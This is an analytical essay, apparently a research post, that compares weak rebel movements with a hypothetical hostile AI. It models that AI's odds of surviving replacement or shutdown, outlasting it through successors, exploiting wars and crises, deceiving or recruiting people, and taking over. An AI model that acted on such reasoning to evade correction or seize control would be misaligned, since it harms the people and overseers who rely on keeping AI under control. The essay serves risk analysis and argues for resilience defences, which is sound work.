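Han and Keskin counted pairs of states that backed opposite sides. If two states support the government and three support the rebels, there are six such pairs. Using wars from 1975 to 2017, they estimated that each additional pair of ordinary opponents lowered the rate at which wars ended by about 8%, and each additional pair of long-standing rivals lowered it by about 31%. If a war had a 10% chance of ending each year, one pair of rivals would reduce that to about 7% and raise the war's expected length from ten years to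 more than fourteen.

They argue that each foreign state forms its own view of the enemy's strength and reliability, so allies struggle to agree on when to make peace. Old rivals also distrust each other's promises. The explanation is plausible, though rivals may be especially likely to join wars that would have been hard to end anyway. There are also exceptions, such as the 1997 war in the Republic of the Congo, which ended in less than a year even though Angola supported the rebels and France supported the president.

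Han and Keskin measured how long wars lasted, not who won them. A longer war gives a weak side more time for some other event to help it. But a sponsor that keeps the rebels fighting may provoke a rival to support the government, making each side harder to defeat without bringing either closer to winning. Researchers who look only at the rebels' sponsor might find that its help had little effect, and miss that the help given to the government had offset it.

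### The end of the Cold War

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union sustained many wars of this kind, and its end changed how people fought civil wars. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010), Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells distinguished guerrilla wars, in which weak rebels avoid a stronger army, from conventional wars between forces with heavy weapons and from wars in which both sides are poorly armed. They found that guerrilla wars made up about two-thirds of civil wars during the Cold War but about a quarter afterwards.

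Kalyvas and Balcells argue that superpower rivalry made guerrilla war unusually common. Foreign money, weapons and training helped weak rebels fight, and revolutionary ideas gave them a model. Foreign aid also gave governments armies strong enough to force those rebels into the hills. When the aid stopped, some governments became so weak that rebels could fight them on equal terms.

The shift away from guerrilla war also affected who won. In *Does Warfare Matter?* (2014), Balcells and Kalyvas found that governments tended to win guerrilla wars, which also lasted longer than other kinds, and that rebels did better in conventional wars. The shift therefore made civil wars more dangerous for governments, although more wars also ended in a settlement. A weak side that kept fighting as guerrillas was using the less successful method, though it may have had no other choice.

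The end of the Cold War was largely an outside event for any one movement, and it could be good or bad luck. It deprived Mengistu of Soviet arms when the Eritreans and Tigrayans were already beating his army, but it also deprived UNITA of its main foreign backers. In a 2001 RAND report, Byman and colleagues thought that states were no longer the only important supporters of insurgents, and that emigrant communities had helped to sustain several strong movements.

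Datasets count wars in Africa, Asia and Latin America that ended in the early 1990s as separate cases, but the same change in Moscow at the end of the Cold War affected many of them. Ten victories with a shared cause are weaker evidence of how often such luck occurs than ten with separate causes.

### Sponsors are not the same as luck

Sponsorship is at best a partial measure of luck. Some rebels had a state's help from the first day of the war, so it was part of their starting position. Others earned their sponsor by fighting well or by careful diplomacy. The statistics seldom separate these cases from help that arrived unexpectedly.

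These statistics also leave out luck that did not come from a foreign sponsor. No foreign army joined the East Timorese, but a financial crisis brought down Suharto. In Cuba, the United States withdrew its support from Batista but gave none to Castro. A dataset that records only help for the rebels would make both victories look more self-reliant than they were. The same dataset would count Guinea-Bissau as a victory with Soviet arms, even though a coup in Lisbon ended the war.

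RAND's counts allow a rough check on the arrival rate invented for the model. The 89 insurgencies lasted about 1,100 years in total, and the insurgents won 26 times, or about 2.4 victories per 100 years of war. If every victory had required an outside event, and movements had turned half of such events into victory, each movement would have had a useful event about once every twenty years (0.05 a year), the same rate as in the model. The match is partly accidental, because some insurgents won without such an event and nobody has measured how many opportunities movements wasted. The estimate also leaves out movements too small for researchers to notice.

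## Whether an AI could count on outside events

The history of protracted war suggests a hopeful reply to Yampolskiy's worry that a hostile AI might wait for decades before it strikes:

1. Weak sides that won by waiting often needed an event they did not control.
2. Such events are rare and hard to foresee.
3. So an AI that was hostile to human control, and weak at the start, could not plan on one.

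Some researchers reject the comparison between AI and rebels. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species that acts largely on its own. If they are right, there will be no hostile AI waiting for outside events to help it. The comparison matters only if some AI systems come to pursue lasting aims that their developers did not intend.

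The claim about past winners is mostly sound. The Chinese Communists probably needed Japan's invasion, and the East Timorese could hardly have won while Suharto ruled. But the Eritreans and Tigrayans had beaten much of Mengistu's army before the Soviet Union stopped arming him, and seven movements on the Dupuy Institute's list won mainly with resources from their own countries. A weak side can sometimes win by slowly becoming strong, without being rescued by outside events, and an AI might do the same.

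### How long it would have to survive

Whether an event is too rare to wait for depends on how long the weak side can last. Suppose a useful event comes at a rate of 0.05 a year, as in the earlier examples, and people correct, replace or shut down the AI at a rate of 1 a year. The event then comes first about 5% of the time. If the AI could turn half of such events into victory, it would win about 2.4% of the time. If people instead stopped the AI at a rate of 0.05 a year, the event would come first half the time and the AI would win a quarter of the time.

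| Defeat rate per year | Average time before defeat, with no event | Event comes first, at 0.05 a year | Event comes first, at 0.20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 year | 5% | 17% |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 20% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 50% | 80% |

A defeat rate of 1 is very high by the standards of guerrilla war. Governments defeated the insurgencies in RAND's study at a rate of about 2 to 4% a year, although the study leaves out most of the movements that failed early. But AI companies often replace a model within a year or two because they have a better one. A hostile AI could therefore lose its chance even if no one suspected it, which rarely happens to rebels.

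The arrival rate is harder to guess. Rebels in Burma could use only events that weakened their own government, whereas an AI used in many countries might be able to exploit a crisis in any of them. A war between states begins about once every two years. If one in ten of these wars were useful to the AI, they alone would account for the rate of 0.05 per year.

AI may also make crises more common. Even without a hostile AI planning it, AI could put many people out of work, speed up an arms race or make attacks on computer systems cheaper. The last column of the table shows the odds if such upheaval made useful events four times as frequent. A short-lived AI would still usually see none, but an AI that could expect to last five years would have an even chance of seeing one.

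### Does replacement count as defeat?

A hostile AI whose aim is its own survival can wait for a helpful outside event only until it is replaced. If its aim is to bring about some state of the world, a successor with the same aim could continue the wait. Rebel movements outlive their members in the same way. The PAIGC, for example, won in Guinea-Bissau after assassins killed its leader, Amílcar Cabral.

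The defeat rate for the aim is then the rate at which developers replace a hostile model with one that doesn't share the aim. If developers replace the model once a year on average and half of the successors share the aim, the defeat rate is 0.5 per year, and the chance that the event comes before defeat is about 9%. The defeat rate would fall to 0.05 only if 19 out of 20 successors shared the aim.

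If the aim came from a training flaw that the developers had not noticed, the same flaw could produce it in a successor without any effort by the older model. But developers change their methods and data often, and two models with similar flaws might still have incompatible aims. Tito and Stalin became enemies even though their parties had almost the same doctrine.

Clausewitz thought that a side with no prospect of a better moment should strike at once, and a hostile AI with a one-in-twenty chance of a useful event has little reason to wait for it. It might gamble early, or it might achieve more of its aims by cooperating with people. An early gamble by a weak system would probably fail and would also alert its developers, but it could still do serious damage.

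### What a crisis would do to an AI

Guerrillas can live on rice and fight with captured rifles, but an AI needs chips, electricity, data centres and people to maintain them. The most advanced chips come from very few factories. A great war, the kind of event that helped the Chinese Communists most, could destroy much of this equipment.

Suppose half of the potentially helpful events destroy the AI instead. Useful events then arrive at a rate of 0.025 a year, and the other 0.025 adds to the defeat rate. If the AI's defeat rate was 0.05 a year, its chance of seeing a useful event before it is defeated falls from 50% to 25%. If the defeat rate was 1 a year, the chance falls from about 5% to just over 2%.

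An AI also has no population of its own to recruit from. The CCP grew from about 40,000 members to more than a million during the war with Japan, mostly by recruiting villagers. Copies of an AI could serve as recruits, but each would need hardware that somebody else owns and pays for. The copies would share weaknesses, so a method that worked against one would probably work against the rest. For anything its copies could not do, the AI would have to persuade, pay or deceive people.

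An AI that rejected all human control might also find no state to sponsor it. France helped the Americans because their independence would hurt Britain and not France. A state would have no such reason to help the AI, because the AI's victory would be a defeat for that state too.

A state could still protect a hostile AI by mistake. The Shah of Iran armed the Iraqi Kurds without wanting them to win, and a government might likewise keep a dangerous system running as a weapon against a rival. Two governments might each refuse to shut down their own AI until the other did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, think China could probably steal the methods used to train a very advanced American model, and perhaps the model itself. If it did, no single government could end the danger by shutting down its own copy.

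### Patience, speed and persuasion

An AI does not age, so it would not face the ten-year limit that reduced the imaginary movement's chances in the model. But patience alone doesn't lower the defeat rate, and an AI that people replace every year or so will almost never last long enough to benefit from being able to wait thirty years.

Speed is a more useful advantage because it makes it easier to exploit an event. In 1945 Viet Minh activists took Hanoi four days after Japan surrendered, while their rivals' troops were still waiting for permission to cross the border. An AI could react to a crisis before human leaders met to discuss it.

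However, many things that decide a crisis are slow, such as moving troops, repairing power stations and getting ministers to agree. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They are writing about the ordinary use of AI, but the same delays would hold back a hostile AI that needed people to act for it.

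AI is already very persuasive, which might help it find allies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

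The AI systems' advantage came from how much and how fast they could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be smaller face to face, where a speaker can't deliver 300 words in an instant.

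Shifting a stranger's opinion in fifteen minutes is also much easier than winning over a government. Even Benjamin Franklin was asking France for something already in its interest. An AI could take advantage of a state's existing interests and could probably recruit some individuals, but it could not easily persuade a state to support that state's own loss of control.

### Could an AI see the event coming?

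AI systems got much better at forecasting world events during 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, they answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

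*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time in 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Skilful forecasting could therefore also earn money, which a weak side usually lacks.

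de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers speed and capacity AI's main advantage over human forecasters. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week, so it can check how often similar things happened in the past for almost every part of a question. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. Its remaining faults include overconfidence and missed connections, which human forecasters have too.

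Metaculus could score its summer questions by December, so they must have concerned events only weeks or months away. An AI planning to wait for an outside event would need to forecast years ahead and predict when a trend would suddenly break. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models did worse at some forecasts of this kind.

The first test used a computer game in which AI players build rival empires. The researchers stopped each game partway through, described the world to a model and asked it to forecast quantities such as an empire's territory, population or treasury. The model gave a range of values with probabilities attached. More capable models tended to forecast more accurately over the shortest period (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately over the longest (−0.42).

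To find out why, Merrill and colleagues gave models the early part of simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models again made worse forecasts than less capable ones, but they made better forecasts when cases grew linearly before falling. The problem was therefore the combination of accelerating growth and a later fall, rather than the fall alone. The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it too far, so their highest estimates were far above the actual number of cases.

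The same pattern appeared in real data on Covid-19, measles, American house prices before the crash and hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still extended the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

These results are only partly bad news for an AI waiting for outside events to help it. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, the more capable models did better. An AI might become good at judging whether a war will break out while still misjudging how far a boom or an epidemic will go before it reverses. The study used models from before May 2026, and some of the errors shrank when the models had information about the type of data.

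Foresight could help an AI prepare for outside events, but it would not make them happen sooner. If an AI with a defeat rate of 1 prepared so well that it could use every event, its chance of winning would rise only from 2.4% to 4.8%. Foresight would help more if it also showed the AI which dangers to avoid. But governments can use the same forecasting tools, which de Neufville thinks AI could make available to everyone, so the strong side may also be better prepared for shocks.

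### The conquistadors did not wait

Kokotajlo's essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso challenges the hopeful argument in a different way, because none of the three conquerors relied on a long wait. The essay argues against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called this kind of thinking a simplistic model of how military conflicts work.

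Cortés landed in Mexico with about one soldier for every thousand in the Aztec capital. He was disobeying his superiors and had to defeat an army they sent to arrest him. Two years later he ruled the city. Kokotajlo argues that steel, horses and guns helped, but that the Spaniards were also more experienced at this kind of conquest. They knew which local powers to turn against each other and when they could get away with breaking their word. Kokotajlo estimates that local allies eventually made up 98% of Cortés's army.

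An AI might overcome its lack of a population in the same way. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover could begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and its advisers would gradually become the real rulers. The group's members would not need to favour AI rule, just as the Aztecs' local enemies were not fighting for a Spanish empire.

The main dispute about the essay concerns smallpox and other diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven out the Spaniards and before Cortés returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's conquest, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. If disease decided these conquests, they are more examples of weak sides that needed luck.

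Kokotajlo answers that even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, the Spaniards were still far weaker than their opponents. Critics reply that a society that has lost most of its people may have no one left to give orders or carry them out, and so lose much more than 90% of its power to resist.

The conquest of Peru supports the critics on this point, because a divided empire could not use its full strength against Pizarro. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo also wrote in the notes *predictions questions about conquistadors* that he expected to find that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war.

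Kokotajlo's case is stronger for Afonso, because disease did not help his campaign. But Afonso had the support of a kingdom, and he took ports and sea routes rather than a whole empire. One reader also suggested that Portuguese ships gave him a larger advantage than Kokotajlo allows, since other traders in the Indian Ocean followed the monsoon winds and were easy to predict.

The essay's sample may also be skewed towards successes. Kokotajlo denies picking only the successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and both fell. But other Spanish expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have survived.

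The conquistadors' victories are therefore good evidence that a weak side need not wait for years, but weaker evidence that it can win without luck. They also show that a newcomer's arrival can help cause the luck. The epidemic in Peru came from contact with Europeans, though Pizarro did not plan it. Similarly, a hostile AI might benefit from disruption caused by other AI systems and the companies that sell them.

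### Fifty attempts

Even if each hostile AI is unlikely to win, people may not be safe, because there could be many such AIs. If fifty AIs each have a 2.4% chance of winning and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one wins is about 70%. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it may be hard to keep the number of attempts small.

Independence is a strong assumption, because fifty AIs waiting at the same time are largely waiting for the same wars and crises, and one quiet decade could make them all fail. Suppose they share every outside event, but people remove each AI at its own random time, and each survivor has its own even chance of exploiting the event. The chance that at least one wins is then about 17%. If they are copies of one model that succeed or fail together, the chance is again 2.4%.

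Fifty AIs that come one after another are more dangerous than fifty at once. If people replace each one after about a year, the series spans nearly 50 years and many different events, so the 70% figure is about right. The total danger then depends more on how many years people keep producing hostile AIs than on how many exist at once.

People may learn from the failures and produce fewer hostile systems, but only if someone notices the failures. A company that replaces a hostile model for commercial reasons learns nothing about the flaw that made it hostile, and may repeat it. The attempts could also fail for a shared reason, such as a lasting improvement in security, in which case the true risk would be lower than 70%.

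### An AI that does not stay weak

The hopeful argument is of little use if an AI can become strong before it needs any luck. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

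Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks that Anthropic, a leading AI company, now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

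Other methods give later dates. Lifland and colleagues got mid-2028 by extending the trend in how much AI companies say their staff gain from AI. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the usual measurements show how close AI is to automating research, because they mostly use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a growing gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

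Even a delay of several years would leave little time for outside events. If useful events occur at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% within two years and about 22% within five. If an AI is going to become very powerful in that time, its success will probably depend much more on how quickly its abilities grow than on whether a war breaks out.

The model can include this possibility as a third rate, the chance per year that a hostile AI becomes strong enough to win without help. If this growth rate is 0.5, with the defeat rate still at 1, the arrival rate at 0.05 and the capacity to exploit an event at one half, the AI's chance of winning is about 34%, and outside events account for one in 21 of its victories. With a growth rate of 0.05, its chance of winning is about 7%, and outside events account for a third of its victories. Nobody knows the real growth rate,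 but these results show that the argument depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress.

One weakness of the objection is that an AI could outdo the best researchers and still lack the power to defeat everyone else. People would have other advanced AI systems on their side, and the hostile AI would have to outgrow those as well. Kokotajlo's essay suggests that a modest lead could be enough, but that depends on how far the conquistadors' success carries over to AI.

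Second, most gains in AI ability today come when a company trains a new model. Next year's strong AI is therefore usually a successor to this year's weak AI, and may not share its aims. This protection would fade if AI systems took over designing their successors. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to give such an AI researcher the right aims, and that using one with the wrong aims to improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

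### Making shocks harder to exploit

People can't prevent every war or financial crisis, but they can make it harder for a hostile AI to exploit one. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They want a broad set of defences that includes giving AI systems the right aims but doesn't rely on that alone. They also think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

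In the model's terms, resilience lowers a hostile AI's capacity to exploit an event. Halving that capacity would cut one short-lived AI's chance of winning from 2.4% to 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds from 70% to 45%. Like the Viet Minh's local branches, resilience is useful even if nobody knows in advance which crisis is coming. It also doesn't require knowing which AI is hostile.

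Some of the work would be valuable in an epidemic or a cyberattack even if no AI ever became hostile. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* proposes protective equipment, systems for cleaning indoor air, and medical countermeasures. The Foundation also plans to help important organisations with little money protect their computers.

Growing dependence on AI could undo some of this work. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. If power or water supplies cannot run without an AI, officials will be reluctant to switch it off during an emergency, when a hostile AI would have the most to gain. A practical test of resilience is therefore whether essential services can run for a while without their AI systems.

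Resilience to shocks helps much less against an AI that doesn't need a shock to win. In the example with a growth rate of 0.5, halving the AI's ability to exploit outside events would lower its chance of winning only from 34% to 33%. Cutting the growth rate to 0.05 would lower that chance to 7%. Lifland and colleagues therefore want companies to pause development of the most advanced AI and governments to follow with an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.
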